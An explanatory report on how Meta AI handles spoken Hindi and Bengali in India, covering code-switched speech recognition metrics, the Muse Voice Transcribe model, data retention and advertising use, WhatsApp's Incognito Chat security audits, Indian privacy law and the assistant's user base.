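Here *-ta* means roughly "the", and the speaker says *train-ta* as one word, so software that looks for a boundary between stretches of English and Bengali will not find one there.

Background noise also makes speech harder to recognize. Traffic can cover part of a word. A television or a relative talking nearby is often worse, because the software has to distinguish the user's words from other speech.

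### Word error rate

Researchers usually score a recogniser by comparing its transcript with a reference, which is a transcript written by a person. The standard measure is the word error rate:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of words the software replaced with a wrong word (substitutions), D is the number it left out (deletions), I is the number it added (insertions), and N is the number of words in the reference transcript.

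Take a slightly longer version of the earlier sentence about a flight:

*Mujhe kal subah ki flight ka status check karna hai.* ("I need to check the status of tomorrow morning's flight.")

This has ten words. Suppose the software writes:

*Mujhe kal sab ki flight status check karna hai na.*

It has replaced *subah* ("morning") with *sab* ("everyone"), left out *ka* and added *na* (a sentence-ending tag, roughly "right?"). There is one error of each type, so the word error rate is (1 + 1 + 1) / 10, or 30%.

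The formula weights the three errors equally, but their effects on the assistant would be very different. A language model can understand the sentence without *ka*, and the extra *na* only changes the tone. Replacing *subah* is more serious because the sentence is now about everyone's flight, and the model has no indication that the user said "morning". Two recognisers with the same error rate could therefore differ considerably in how well they work as the first stage of a voice assistant.

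### One word in two scripts

Scoring gets more complicated when a sentence mixes languages. Suppose that the person who wrote the reference put the Hindi words in Devanagari and the English words in Latin letters. Here is how two other transcripts of the same sentence would score:

| Transcript | Words that differ from the reference | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| मुझे कल सुबह की flight का status check करना है (the reference) | None | 0% |
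| मुझे कल सुबह की फ्लाइट का स्टेटस चेक करना है | The three English words | 30% |
| Mujhe kal subah ki flight ka status check karna hai | The seven Hindi words | 70% |

All three transcripts contain exactly the right words. But the second gets the same score as the one missing the word "morning", and the third scores far worse, even though many Indians would type the sentence that way.

One solution is to convert both transcripts to a single script before comparing them. This removes most of the false errors, but spelling differences can still cause some. "Flight" in Devanagari can be written फ्लाइट or, with a dot under the first letter, फ़्लाइट, and a simple comparison treats these as different words.

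Another solution is to accept either script. *Vaani Benchmark V1.0* (2026), a test of Hindi recognition, marks each English word in its reference transcripts with the original English spelling. If a recogniser writes "flight", the researchers compare it with the Latin version, and if it writes फ्लाइट, they compare it with the Devanagari one, so they don't have to convert the recogniser's output.

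*Synthetic-to-Real Code-Switched ASR* (2026) uses several measures for podcasts that mix English with Nepali, which is related to Hindi and also written in Devanagari. A "script confusion rate" separately measures errors in the choice of script. The main score, the mixed error rate, counts errors by word in English and by character in Nepali. The paper's reason is that Nepali words carry a lot of grammar in their endings, so a recogniser can get only the ending wrong. The ordinary word error rate would count the whole word as wrong.

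If each Devanagari vowel sign counts as a character and spaces are ignored, the same method gives the flight sentence 23 units, made up of 20 characters in the seven Hindi words and one unit for each of the three English words. Writing सब (*sab*) for सुबह (*subah*) loses two characters, leaving out का (*ka*) loses two more, and adding ना (*na*) inserts two. The mixed error rate is 6/23, or about 26%, compared with a word error rate of 30%. The difference is larger when the recogniser gets only an ending wrong. The method should suit Bengali too, since Bengali also joins endings to words, as in *train-ta*.

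The Nepali researchers also count errors separately in words next to a change of language. In the flight sentence, the missing *ka* would count because it stands between two English words, but the mistake in *subah* would not. A high error score on these words shows that the recogniser has trouble with the switching itself and isn't simply weak in one of the languages.

For a voice assistant, scores that accept either script are usually more useful, because a language model that has learned both should interpret फ्लाइट as easily as "flight". The choice of script matters more in dictation, where the user sees the text and may have to correct it before sending.

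### What tests of other systems found

*Vaani Benchmark V1.0* is the most relevant study for Hindi because it scores the Hindi words and the mixed-in English words separately. Every system it tested did worse on the English words. Shrutam-HindiASR-1.0, a Hindi recogniser, replaced 12.8% of Hindi words and 28.3% of English words with something else. For Google's Chirp 3, the figures were 10.2% and 12.8%.

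These figures count only substitutions, so the full word error rates, which also include missing and added words, would be higher. The two systems still differ greatly. They are fairly close on Hindi words, so someone who compared them only on pure Hindi could easily conclude that they were about equally good for Indian users. Chirp's training probably included much more English, though the scores alone aren't enough to confirm that.

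The assistant needs to get all three English words in the flight sentence right. If errors struck each word independently, Shrutam would get at least one of the three wrong about 63% of the time, and Chirp about 34% of the time. These figures are rough because real errors tend to cluster in difficult recordings, but even a modest error rate per word adds up over a short request. An assistant could still recover from some of these errors, because a language model can often infer the intended word from the rest of the sentence.

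The same researchers compared recordings by type of noise, using tags that annotators had added. They found background speech particularly challenging. Chirp 3 handled it best, while Whisper-large-v3, a version of OpenAI's widely used open speech recogniser, had a much higher error rate. The study can't show exactly how much the noise itself raises error rates, because the noisy and clean recordings contain different sentences, and a noisy recording might also have a stronger accent or harder words. Chirp's lead is a safer finding because it comes from comparing systems on the same type of recording.

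*CoSE-E* (2026) tests mixed speech in business settings across several pairs of languages. It compares each system's error rate on mixed speech with its error rate on each of the two languages alone. Mixing raised the word error rate by a statistically significant amount in 39 of 62 comparisons (63%). This is good evidence that mixed speech is generally harder, but it also suggests that the extra difficulty is sometimes too small to distinguish from ordinary variation between sentences.

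The 62 comparisons leave out Whisper, which failed in a different way. Users can normally set the language for Whisper to transcribe, but the researchers left this setting blank because the speech was in two languages. Whisper then picked one language and translated the rest of the speech into English instead of transcribing it. On Chinese mixed with English, this raised its word error rate by as much as 250 percentage points. The rate can exceed 100% because added words count as errors.

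For a voice assistant, a translation could be less harmful than that number suggests. If Whisper translated a Hindi question accurately into English, the language model could still answer it, though it might well answer in English. A fluent but wrong translation is more dangerous, because the text would contain no sign of the error that the model or the user could detect.

Neither the Vaani benchmark nor the Nepali one covers Bengali. Bengali speakers mix in English much as Hindi speakers do, so recognisers probably have similar trouble with their English words. A system trained on less Bengali than Hindi would probably also make more mistakes on Bengali words than on Hindi ones. Both are guesses about recognisers in general, and the gap between the two languages could be very different in Meta's app.

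### What Meta may have used in May

In its announcement of 12 May, quoted in TestingCatalog's *Meta to release Muse Spark in Voice Mode and Meta Glasses* (2026), Meta did not explain how the software recognises speech, and it does not appear to have done so since. Recognition could work in at least three ways.

Meta may have used another company's software for the phone app. It had already done so on its glasses, using Sarvam's tools for Hindi and, according to Meta's help page, unnamed partners for Bengali. The same suppliers could have worked on the phone app, which would help explain how it supported spoken Bengali before Meta listed the language for typed chats. This is speculation, because Meta didn't credit any other company when it launched the phone feature.

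Meta also had its own Omnilingual models, which Wang had mentioned in Delhi. *Omnilingual ASR* reports that they cover over 500 languages that no speech recognition system had covered before. The researchers combined public data with new recordings gathered through paid local partners.

CIOL names Hindi, Marathi, Malayalam, Telugu, Punjabi and Urdu among the Indian languages, and much smaller ones such as Kui and Mahasu Pahari. Bengali is not among CIOL's examples, but Meta is very unlikely to have left one of the largest languages out of the 1,600 it covers. The list also includes Rajbanshi, a language of northern West Bengal that a system trained only on Kolkata Bengali might handle poorly.

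Because Meta released these models openly, researchers can run them on their own Hindi or Bengali recordings and measure the errors. Nobody outside Meta can do this directly with the recogniser behind the May feature, since users reach it only through the app. A good result from the open models would not show that the app works equally well. A company may choose one system for fast replies in live conversation and another to cover as many languages as possible.

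The third possibility is that Meta used a model related to Muse Spark. Muse Voice Transcribe, from September 2026, is one such model, and Meta has said much more about it than about anything it used in May.

### How Muse Voice Transcribe works

IANS's *Meta launches 'Muse Voice Transcribe' with native support for five Indian languages* (2026) quotes Meta's description of Muse Voice Transcribe as "an autoregressive multimodal model from the Muse Spark family". "Autoregressive" means the model produces text one token at a time, taking into account what it has already written. "Multimodal" means it handles more than one kind of data, here sound and text.

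The model divides incoming sound into 80-millisecond chunks and converts each into a single "soft token", a set of numbers that it can process alongside text tokens. After each chunk, the model either writes a text token or waits for more sound. If someone takes four seconds to say the ten-word flight sentence, the model receives 50 chunks, an average of five per word.

A model's transcript is usually more accurate if the model waits for more audio, because later sounds help to identify earlier ones. For example, many Indians pronounce "status" with a long first vowel, so it starts like "station". A model can't distinguish the two words from "stay-" alone, but one or two more chunks of audio will probably be enough. The next word can also help if it is "check", since people check a status more often than a station.

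A simple live system waits the same time before writing each word. Muse Voice Transcribe waits longer for difficult words than for easy ones, which Meta calls "adaptive delay". Suppose nine of the ten words in the flight sentence need a delay of two chunks, or 160 milliseconds, and "status" needs eight chunks, or 640 milliseconds. To get "status" right, a system with a fixed delay would have to wait 640 milliseconds for every word. With adaptive delay, the average wait would be (9 × 160 + 640) / 10, or 208 milliseconds.

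That saving matters most for live captions and dictation, where people watch the words appear. In a voice conversation, the language model normally needs the whole question before it can answer, so the user mostly notices the delay on the last word. A hard word in the middle of the sentence doesn't delay the answer if the speech recognizer has caught up by the end.

Meta used reinforcement learning to teach the model when to wait. The model tries different outputs, a formula gives each one a reward, and training makes high-reward outputs more likely. Meta multiplied one part of the reward, based on the word error rate, by another based on the delay. IANS does not report how Meta calculated either part, so the numbers below are invented. Each part runs from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

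| Behaviour | Accuracy | Speed | Average of the two | Accuracy × speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes every word at once, often wrongly | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Waits a long time for every word | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.575 | 0.19 |
| Waits only for hard words | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.625 | 0.36 |

Because Meta multiplies the two parts, a low score on either one lowers the whole reward, and the model that waits only for hard words gets the highest reward in this example. If Meta had averaged the parts, the hasty model would have got the highest reward, because its perfect speed would have made up for a terrible transcript.

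Multiplying the two scores also makes extra speed worth more when the transcript is accurate. Raising the speed score by 0.10 adds 0.08 to the reward at an accuracy of 0.80 but only 0.03 at an accuracy of 0.30. The model therefore earns little extra reward for speed until it gets most of the words right.

According to Meta, Muse Voice Transcribe ranked first on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard for live speech-to-text on 1 September 2026. The ranking is a good sign of the model's overall quality, but it doesn't show how well the model handles any one language. The technology site KOCPC criticised another of Meta's comparisons, which measured how often systems attribute speech to the wrong person. Muse Voice Transcribe had an average error rate of 17.5% on three public datasets. KOCPC noted that the chart left out Google's Gemini 3.5 Transcribe and the fast recogniser Soniox, and suspected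 that Meta had picked its rivals selectively. Attribution errors matter little to someone talking alone to a phone, but they would matter in a recording of a family or a meeting.

### Using the model for mixed speech

Meta sells access to Muse Voice Transcribe to outside developers for $3 per 1,000 minutes of audio, or 18 cents an hour. Developers can connect the model to Pipecat and LiveKit, two toolkits for building voice assistants. According to Pipecat's *Meta Speech-to-Text* and LiveKit's documentation, they can name the languages the model should favour, or leave the setting blank and let the model detect the language.

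Naming both Hindi and English should work well for Hinglish, because it narrows the model's options without limiting it to one language. Pipecat's default setting favours English alone, so developers building apps for Hindi speakers have to change it. Developers can also supply keywords, such as the names of railway stations. According to Pipecat, this makes the model more likely to recognise a word but does not guarantee the spelling.

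The model can't change these settings during a session. To handle a user who switches from Hindi to Bengali, the app must name both languages at the start, use automatic detection, or reconnect. Automatic detection is hardest with very short remarks. A user might follow up a question with just *kal*, Hindi for "tomorrow", and Bengali has nearly the same word with the same meaning.

LiveKit's version also doesn't pass the app the language the model detected. To reply in the same language, the app has to work it out from the transcript, which is easy when the text is in Bengali script and harder when it is in Latin letters.

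None of this shows how Meta AI handled mixed speech in May. Meta introduced Muse Voice Transcribe almost four months later and said it was already in use for dictation in Meta AI for Mac and in Muse Code. Meta described it as its first model for real-time audio perception, which suggests that the May feature used something else, although that feature could have run on an unfinished version of the model.

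### Does it cover Bengali?

Meta trained Muse Voice Transcribe on more than 70 languages and "validated" 25 of them for the launch. IANS reports that the model supports five major Indian languages but does not name them. Punjabi Jagran's *ਬੋਲਦੇ ਹੀ ਟੈਸਟ ’ਚ ਬਦਲ ਜਾਵੇਗੀ ਆਵਾਜ਼* (2026) names the five, citing a Meta press release, and Bengali is not among them. But LiveKit and Pipecat each include Bengali in their lists of 25 languages that developers can tell the model to favour.

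| Language | Punjabi Jagran, citing Meta's press release | LiveKit and Pipecat |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | Yes | Yes |
| Tamil | Yes | Yes |
| Telugu | Yes | Yes |
| Kannada | Yes | Yes |
| Malayalam | Yes | No |
| Bengali | No | Yes |
| Marathi | No | Yes |

The developers' lists are probably the better guide, because they name every language and their total matches the 25 that Meta says it validated. But LiveKit and Pipecat describe these as languages the model can favour, without saying that they are the ones Meta validated. Both toolkits connect to the same Meta service and presumably took their lists from Meta's documentation, so the two lists aren't independent evidence.

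The developers' lists include Malay, the language of Malaysia, which someone could easily have confused with Malayalam, the language of Kerala. That might explain part of the conflict, but not why the press release left out Bengali and Marathi. Meta may have counted Bengali as a language of Bangladesh rather than India, but that wouldn't explain the omission of Marathi, which is overwhelmingly an Indian language.

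If Bengali is among the 25 validated languages, Meta had tested the model on it by September and was satisfied with the result. But Meta does not appear to have published the error rate it required or a separate result for Bengali, so validation is weak evidence of how often the model gets a Bengali sentence right. If Bengali is not among the 25, the model may still recognise it, because Meta trained the model on at least 45 languages it had not validated.

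Neither answer would reveal much about the phone app in May. Meta could have offered Bengali that month through a partner's recogniser or an older system of its own, whether or not it later validated Bengali for Muse Voice Transcribe. A good Bengali result for the September model would not show that the app handled Bengali as well in May.

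## What happens to what Indian users say to the assistant

Meta by default keeps what people say to Meta AI and uses it to improve its products. Since December 2025 it has almost certainly also been able to use these conversations to choose advertisements for people in India. Indian law will require companies to explain such uses and, with some exceptions, get consent, but only from May 2027.

### Recordings and transcripts in the app

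A spoken question can leave two records, a sound recording and a transcript. The recording reveals more because it captures the speaker's accent and anyone talking in the background.

Meta writes on a help page about the Meta AI app that voice conversations "are stored by default" and may be used to improve its AI and other products. It adds that the "option to disable voice recordings storage is no longer available". Meta wrote the page for glasses owners whose old companion app was becoming the Meta AI app, so it predates the May 2026 feature. But the wording covers Meta AI in general, so it probably applies to people in India who talk to the assistant on a phone.

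Users can export their information or delete all their chats in the app's "Data & privacy" settings, and Fox News reports that deleting a prompt also deletes its voice recording. A separate control covers details the assistant has saved about the user, such as being vegetarian, so anyone who wants to remove everything would need to check both. Deleting a chat is also unlikely to undo any training Meta has already done on its transcript.

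When the assistant can't answer a question by itself, Meta also shares messages and general information, such as the user's region, with other companies it calls "select partners".

### Different rules for the glasses

Meta has a separate privacy notice for its glasses, with a version for each country. Here is how the Indian and American versions compare with the help page for the app:

| Meta's page | Voice recordings | Transcripts |
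|---|---|---|
| Help page for the app | Kept by default; users can delete them but not turn storage off | Kept by default |
| Glasses notice for India | Kept only if the owner agrees | Kept by default; owners can turn this off |
| Glasses notice for the United States | Kept by default; owners can delete them | Kept by default; owners can delete them |

Under Meta's *AI Glasses Voice Privacy Notice* (2025) for India, Meta keeps stored recordings and transcripts for up to a year. If it detects that the glasses started listening by accident, it deletes that recording within 90 days. An owner who turns storage off can still use voice, and Meta then deletes each recording and transcript immediately after processing it. Recordings and transcripts already stored stay for up to a year unless the owner deletes them in the voice activity log.

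Employees and outside contractors review some of the stored material to check whether the glasses responded correctly. Meta changes the pitch of the recordings to protect the speaker's privacy, but that wouldn't hide a spoken name or address.

The Indian notice may not cover conversations with Meta AI. It took effect on 22 July 2025, two months after Meta launched the assistant on glasses in India, yet it mentions the Meta AI service only for US residents. Its terms also resemble those that Meta's *AI Glasses Voice Privacy Notice* (2025) for the United States sets for Ray-Ban Stories, an older model without Meta AI. Meta may have written the Indian notice for simple commands, such as taking a photo, and never updated it. Still, the notice covers using voice to "get information", so Indian owners have good reason to expect the off switch to work for the assistant too.

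Meta argues that keeping recordings helps its products understand regional dialects and accents. This argument is stronger in India than in most places because spoken Hindi varies so much and many of its varieties have little transcribed speech. But it doesn't explain why app users can't refuse. Under its Indian terms for the glasses, Meta asks people to volunteer their recordings, and it could do the same in the app.

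### Advertising

In October 2025 Meta (2025) announced that from 16 December it would use voice and text conversations with its AI features to personalise posts and advertisements. In Meta's example, someone who chats about hiking might start to see hiking groups, friends' posts about trails and advertisements for boots.

Meta said the change would apply in "most regions" but didn't list them. The Independent's *Meta to target ads based on your conversations with its AI chatbot* reports that the only exceptions were the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea, and that users elsewhere could not opt out. *Meta to use AI chats to power ads, starting December 16* (2025), from the Indian trade publication Storyboard18, gives the same three exceptions. India is not among them, so the policy should have applied there for five months before the voice launch. Fortune (2025) reports that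 Meta excluded conversations from before 16 December, but that exclusion doesn't cover anything said through the May feature.

Meta argues that people expect its services to respond to their interests, and that a chat about hiking is a signal much like a "like" on a hiking page. Users can adjust what they see through Ads Preferences. Meta says it doesn't use conversations about health, religion, politics, sexual orientation, ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs or trade union membership to show ads.

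The comparison with a "like" somewhat understates how private these conversations can be, since people ask an assistant about things they would never post. The list of excluded topics helps, but it is hard to decide which questions fall under it. A question about managing diabetes is plainly about health, while one about where to buy sugar-free sweets in Kolkata might count as shopping, although it also hints that the user may have diabetes.

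Thirty-six organisations, including the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), asked the US Federal Trade Commission to stop the plan, which one of them called "chatbot surveillance". Naidu (2025), in *Instagram begins use of AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*, found that the revised privacy policy covers uses beyond advertising on Meta's own apps, including measurement services for businesses, advertisements on Meta's wider Audience Network, and sharing information with others, such as law enforcement. Instagram also removed a statement that it would not share identifying details, such as a username, with third parties unless the user's messages to the AI contained them.

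Meta combines information only across accounts that a user has added to the same Accounts Center, its tool for linking them. This matters for Indians who mainly use WhatsApp, because Meta says it won't use their WhatsApp chats with Meta AI to personalise Facebook or Instagram if they haven't added their WhatsApp account. But the new voice conversations were in the separate Meta AI app. If a WhatsApp user logged in to that app with an Instagram account, Meta could probably use what they said there for such personalisation.

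### Incognito Chat

WhatsApp introduced a more private option, Incognito Chat, on 13 May 2026, the day after Meta's global voice announcement. Meta's *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* (2026) promises that "no one — not even Meta — can read your conversations." Meta doesn't save them, and the messages disappear by default. If this works as described, Meta has no transcript to use for training or advertising. WhatsApp can still see that somebody opened an Incognito Chat, according to ChatAI's *WhatsApp’s New Incognito Chat Lets Users Talk to AI Privately* (2026).

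Incognito Chat did not protect the voice conversations that launched in India that week. ChatAI reports that the feature accepted only text at launch, and that WhatsApp's head, Will Cathcart, said voice and images were in development. Meta said it would roll out Incognito Chat on both WhatsApp and the standalone app "over the coming months", but did not name countries.

Incognito Chat depends on a system called Private Processing. Normally a company's servers have to decrypt a question before a language model can answer it, and the company could read the question at that point. Private Processing runs the model inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a computer that is meant to keep out even the computer's owner.

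Meta's technical paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last updated October 2026) describes how a phone sends a question to the sealed environment. The phone first gets an anonymous credential, which proves that it is running a genuine copy of WhatsApp without identifying the user. It then connects through another company's relay, which hides the phone's internet address from Meta. Next it checks a fingerprint of the environment's software against a public log that Cloudflare keeps. If the two match, the phone and the environment agree on an encryption key that nobody else has, and the phone then sends the question.

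Meta can't quietly swap in software that copies people's chats, because it would have to record the new version in the public log, where outside researchers could find it. Meta could therefore still look at chats, but only by risking discovery. That guarantee is much stronger than a promise in a privacy policy.

The hardware also has weaknesses. Meta acknowledges that the main memory on the graphics chips is not encrypted, nor are the links between chips when a model runs on several. Someone with physical access could in theory intercept data there. Meta argues that the speed of these connections and the lack of commercial equipment for tapping them make this difficult. That argument is reasonable for an ordinary thief but less reassuring for Meta itself, which has physical access to the machines.

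By October the paper also described how the system could carry live media, such as the audio in a voice call. That suggests Meta was preparing to support speech, but it doesn't show that Incognito Chat had added it.

### What the auditors found

The security firm Trail of Bits audited Private Processing before WhatsApp launched the first features that use it. In *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), the firm reports 28 problems, eight of which could have let attackers get around the privacy guarantees.

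The system loaded some configuration files after taking the fingerprint, so a malicious insider at Meta could have used those files to add code that recorded every message. The fingerprint would still have been correct, so the phone would have sent the question. Meta fixed this flaw by strictly checking what the files could contain.

Another flaw would have let an attacker who broke into a sealed environment once steal its proof of identity and keys, then use them indefinitely to run a fake server that phones would trust. Meta now ties each proof to a random number from that connection, so a stolen proof won't work on later connections.

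Before launch, Meta fixed 16 of the 28 problems completely and four partly, and chose not to fix eight minor ones. Trail of Bits concluded that the approach can work if Meta gets hundreds of details right. It also noted that outsiders still had trouble rebuilding the software exactly, which they need to do to check it properly. NCC Group (2025) also assessed WhatsApp's message summaries at Meta's request.

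Both audits are good evidence that Meta took the design seriously, but the firms did them before Incognito Chat existed. No one appears to have published an independent assessment of the chat feature itself.

### The price of not looking

Incognito Chat deprives Meta of useful feedback. If the assistant keeps misunderstanding a Bengali idiom, Meta's engineers can find the user's correction in an ordinary chat and train on it, but in an Incognito Chat they can't see that anything went wrong. The loss would be greater with speech, because recordings of real people mixing Hindi or Bengali with English are the most useful training data for a speech recogniser. Meta can pay people to make test recordings, but those speakers may not talk the way they do at home.

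Social Media Today called it reckless to offer the feature while Meta AI is still in development, because nobody would know if it gave bad health advice or helped someone build a bomb. eWeek's *WhatsApp’s Incognito Chat Makes Meta AI Conversations Private* raises the related question of who can scrutinise such a system.

According to Meta's technical paper, Private Processing can run models that classify a request inside the sealed environment, and it is designed so that Meta can't infer the results from the traffic. A filter could therefore block a dangerous question without reporting the person who asked it. But Meta would not learn how often the filter failed in real use, so the critics have a point. Outside researchers can still test the assistant with their own questions.

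### Indian data protection law

The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 is India's first general privacy law for digital data. It requires consent to be free, specific and informed, and as easy to withdraw as to give. The government published detailed rules in November 2025, which Mondaq describes as covering notices, consent, security, complaints, retention, children's data and processing outside India. Most of this was still not in force in December 2026:

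| From | What takes effect |
|---|---|
| 13 November 2025 | Definitions, and the provisions that set up the Data Protection Board |
| 13 November 2026 | Registration of consent managers |
| 13 May 2027 | The main duties, including consent notices and breach reporting, and the penalties |

(The law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas puts each date a day later.)

When Meta launched voice conversations in May 2026, the Act did not yet require the company to give Indians a consent notice. Rules from 2011 were still in force, according to Maheshwari & Co., but they mainly protect listed kinds of sensitive data, such as passwords, financial details and health records. They treat voice patterns as biometric data only where a system uses them to authenticate someone, so they probably don't cover an ordinary question about cricket.

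The November 2026 change made little practical difference to Meta AI users. It let companies apply to become consent managers, which are licensed services through which people will be able to give, review and withdraw permissions for many apps in one place (IANS, *Personal data protection*, 2026). *India opens consent manager registration with a ₹2 crore net worth floor* (Rijo, 2026) explains that people can't use these services until the May 2027 provisions start.

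The board that is supposed to register these services and enforce the law had no members. The ministry invited applications for a chairperson and four members on 6 May 2026, a week before the voice launch, but had not finalised the appointments by 14 November, according to Hindustan Times' *Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members* (2026). *India's Data Protection Board* (Chaudhary, 2026) notes that courts had meanwhile begun referring people to the board.

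In July 2024, soon after Meta AI arrived in India, the digital rights group SFLC.in (2024) asked the government to stop the rollout because Meta was training its AI on people's public posts. It argued that EU law obliged platforms to offer an opt-out while Indian law did not, and called Meta's existing process "long-winded and obfuscating". Meta later exempted the EU, but not India, from its advertising policy. This fits the group's complaint, although Meta didn't give Indian law as a reason.

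Regulators still had some power in the meantime. In November 2024 India's competition authority fined Meta 2.13 billion rupees, about $26 million, over a 2021 update that let WhatsApp share user data with other Meta companies without giving users a real choice, according to IAPP (2024). Meta AI could face a similar objection under the 2027 duties. If Meta relies on consent to keep voice recordings or use conversations for advertising, that consent will be hard to describe as freely given and easy to withdraw while users must stop using the assistant to refuse either one.

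## How large India is for Meta AI

India probably has more Meta AI users than any other country, but Meta does not appear to have published how many. In public, Meta has either ranked India without giving a number or given numbers for something else, such as the assistant's users worldwide.

### Meta's figures in date order

On 31 July 2024, five weeks after Meta AI launched in India, Meta's chief financial officer, Susan Li, told investors that promising results on WhatsApp had "coincided with India becoming our largest market for Meta AI usage", according to the Indian news agency PTI. Li did not say whether "usage" meant the number of users or the number of questions. Five weeks is also early to judge lasting use, because a new button in an app that people open all day attracts many who try it only once. Li did mention retention, which suggests that a fair number came back.

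In May 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said Meta AI had reached one billion monthly active users worldwide. In October, Meta's *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025) still put the figure at more than a billion. A monthly count can make a product built into other apps look more heavily used than it is, because someone who asks WhatsApp's assistant one question in a month counts as much as someone who asks it twenty a day.

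Alexandr Wang said at the Delhi summit in February 2026 that about 500 million people in India use Meta's apps. That figure includes people who never use Meta AI, so it measures the assistant's potential audience. Wang also called India "one of the most important countries for Meta, full stop", as quoted in The Mainstream's *Meta highlights India as key market to accelerate personal superintelligence vision* (2026).

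The figures since Muse Spark's release are about growth. In Meta's *First Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), held on 29 April, Li reported a double-digit percentage rise in Meta AI sessions per user. She also said that Muse Spark now powered direct chats with Meta AI across the company's apps. Two weeks later, Indian news reports still described this rollout as a plan, so more Indians on WhatsApp may have had the new model in mid-May than those reports suggest.

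In May, Will Cathcart, then head of WhatsApp, said India had the most monthly active users of Meta AI and that chats had increased since Muse Spark arrived. This is the most useful of the claims about India because it specifies monthly users, but it gives only a ranking without a user count, and Cathcart was speaking for WhatsApp.

By July, 60% more people worldwide were using the assistant each day than before Meta rebuilt it around Muse Spark, according to Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026). Zuckerberg did not say how many people used it daily before the rebuild, so the number of users can't be calculated from this figure. Growth in India could have been faster or slower.

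The October results don't show how large India is for Meta AI either. Veiga (2026) reports in *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* that Meta's family of apps averaged 3.64 billion daily users, and that the separate Muse agent had more than 10 million accounts, all in the United States and Canada.

### A rough estimate

We can use these numbers to guess how many Indians use the assistant. Meta's apps had 3.56 billion daily users worldwide in March 2026. If Wang's 500 million Indians were daily users too, India had about 14% of the total. If Indians were also as likely as everyone else to use the assistant, they would make up 140 million of its billion monthly users.

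The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two. If Wang was counting monthly users, India's share would be smaller, because Meta's worldwide monthly total is larger than its daily one. But Zuckerberg said in July that people use Meta AI most on WhatsApp, India's main messaging app, which would raise India's share.

### From WhatsApp to voice

None of this shows that Indians want to talk to Meta AI. The reported lead is for WhatsApp, while the new voice conversations were in the standalone app, which far fewer people have.

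The best figures on the Meta AI app come from firms that estimate downloads. BusinessGhana's *Meta AI app climbs to No 5 on the App Store* (2026) reports that the app rose from 57th to 5th on Apple's US store the day after Muse Spark came out. A summary of that article on Performance Golf's website adds that people had downloaded the app 60.5 million times worldwide, 25 million of them in 2026, and that India was the leading market, ahead of the United States, Brazil, Pakistan and Mexico. India's first place is easy to believe, but the summary is weak evidence because it is second-hand and appears on a golf site.

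Even if each of those downloads represented a current user, they would make up only about 6% of Meta AI's billion monthly users. The summary does not include India's share of the downloads. If it was 30%, about 18 million Indians had downloaded the app by April, fewer than 4% of the 500 million on Meta's apps.

Some of those people may have wanted the app only for their glasses. Meta made it by renaming Meta View, the glasses' old companion app. Appfigures' *Meta Finally Joined the AI Race, Taking on ChatGPT and Grok* (2025) estimates that Meta View already had 2.5 million downloads. Download counts also include people who soon deleted the app.

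WhatsApp's payment service shows that Indians don't necessarily adopt whatever Meta offers them. In August 2025 it handled 78 million transactions on India's instant payment network, according to the National Payments Corporation of India, less than 1% of the 9.15 billion handled by the market leader, PhonePe. Hundreds of millions of Indians already had WhatsApp. The comparison is a little unfair because regulators had limited how many people could use the payment service, but that limit had ended eight months earlier, at the end of 2024.

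The text figures may also understate the demand for voice. In the 2011 census, about a quarter of Indians aged seven or over could not read and write. Many others find typing in an Indian script slow. In Delhi, Wang praised a voice-first service from the organisation I-STEM that helps some of India's more than 20 million people with disabilities find education and work, according to Digital Watch. These groups gain the most from speech and are probably under-represented among people who type to Meta AI. However, they would first have to find the app, install it and log in, all of which involves reading.

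### Who speaks Hindi or Bengali

The 2011 census is still the latest with results on language, as the next count is due to finish in 2027. It recorded 528 million people with Hindi as their first language and 97 million with Bengali, together 52% of the population of 1.21 billion. The other 585 million or so had different first languages. The table compares the spoken languages reported for Meta AI's app in May 2026 with those Google announced in October 2024 for Gemini Live, the voice mode of its Gemini assistant.

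| First language | Speakers in 2011 (millions) | Share of population | Meta AI app | Gemini Live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 528 | 43.6% | Yes | Yes |
| Bengali | 97 | 8.0% | Yes | Yes |
| Marathi | 83 | 6.9% | No | Yes |
| Telugu | 81 | 6.7% | No | Yes |
| Tamil | 69 | 5.7% | No | Yes |
| Gujarati | 55 | 4.6% | No | Yes |
| Urdu | 51 | 4.2% | No | Yes |
| Kannada | 44 | 3.6% | No | Yes |
| Odia | 38 | 3.1% | No | No |
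| Malayalam | 35 | 2.9% | No | Yes |
| Punjabi | 33 | 2.7% | No | No |

Bengali has the second-largest number of first-language speakers in India, which is probably enough reason for Meta to have chosen it. But each further language adds far fewer people than Hindi does. Hindi and Bengali together cover 52% of the population, and the seven other languages Google supports raise that to 86%.

The 52% could understate or overstate the share of Indians who can comfortably use the feature. Many Indians speak Hindi as a second or third language, and counting them raises the share for Hindi alone to about 57%. Adding all Bengali speakers gives 66%, but the real total is lower because some people speak both. Urdu speakers could probably use the feature too, since everyday spoken Urdu is very close to Hindi.

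The figure is too high if the recogniser struggles with Hindi's many varieties. Of the 528 million people the census counts under Hindi, only 322 million named "Hindi" itself as their mother tongue. The other 206 million named something else, including 51 million who named Bhojpuri. If the app understood only standard Hindi and Bengali, and nobody spoke either as a second language, it would serve about 35% of the population.

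About 129 million people, or 11%, reported speaking English as a first, second or third language, but many of them also speak Hindi or Bengali, so English extends the launch's reach by less than that figure. The people worst served are those in the south and west who speak neither Hindi nor English. Telugu speakers, for example, could in theory talk to Meta AI in Telugu, but only if they bought Meta's glasses.

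### What an Indian user is worth

Meta earns far more from an American user than from an Indian one. It last published revenue per user by region for the final quarter of 2023, when it earned $68.44 per user in the United States and Canada and $5.52 in Asia-Pacific, a twelvefold difference. Each figure is Meta's total revenue from a region divided by the number of people who used Facebook or Messenger there in a month. Asia-Pacific includes rich countries such as Japan and Australia, so the figure for India alone was probably lower.

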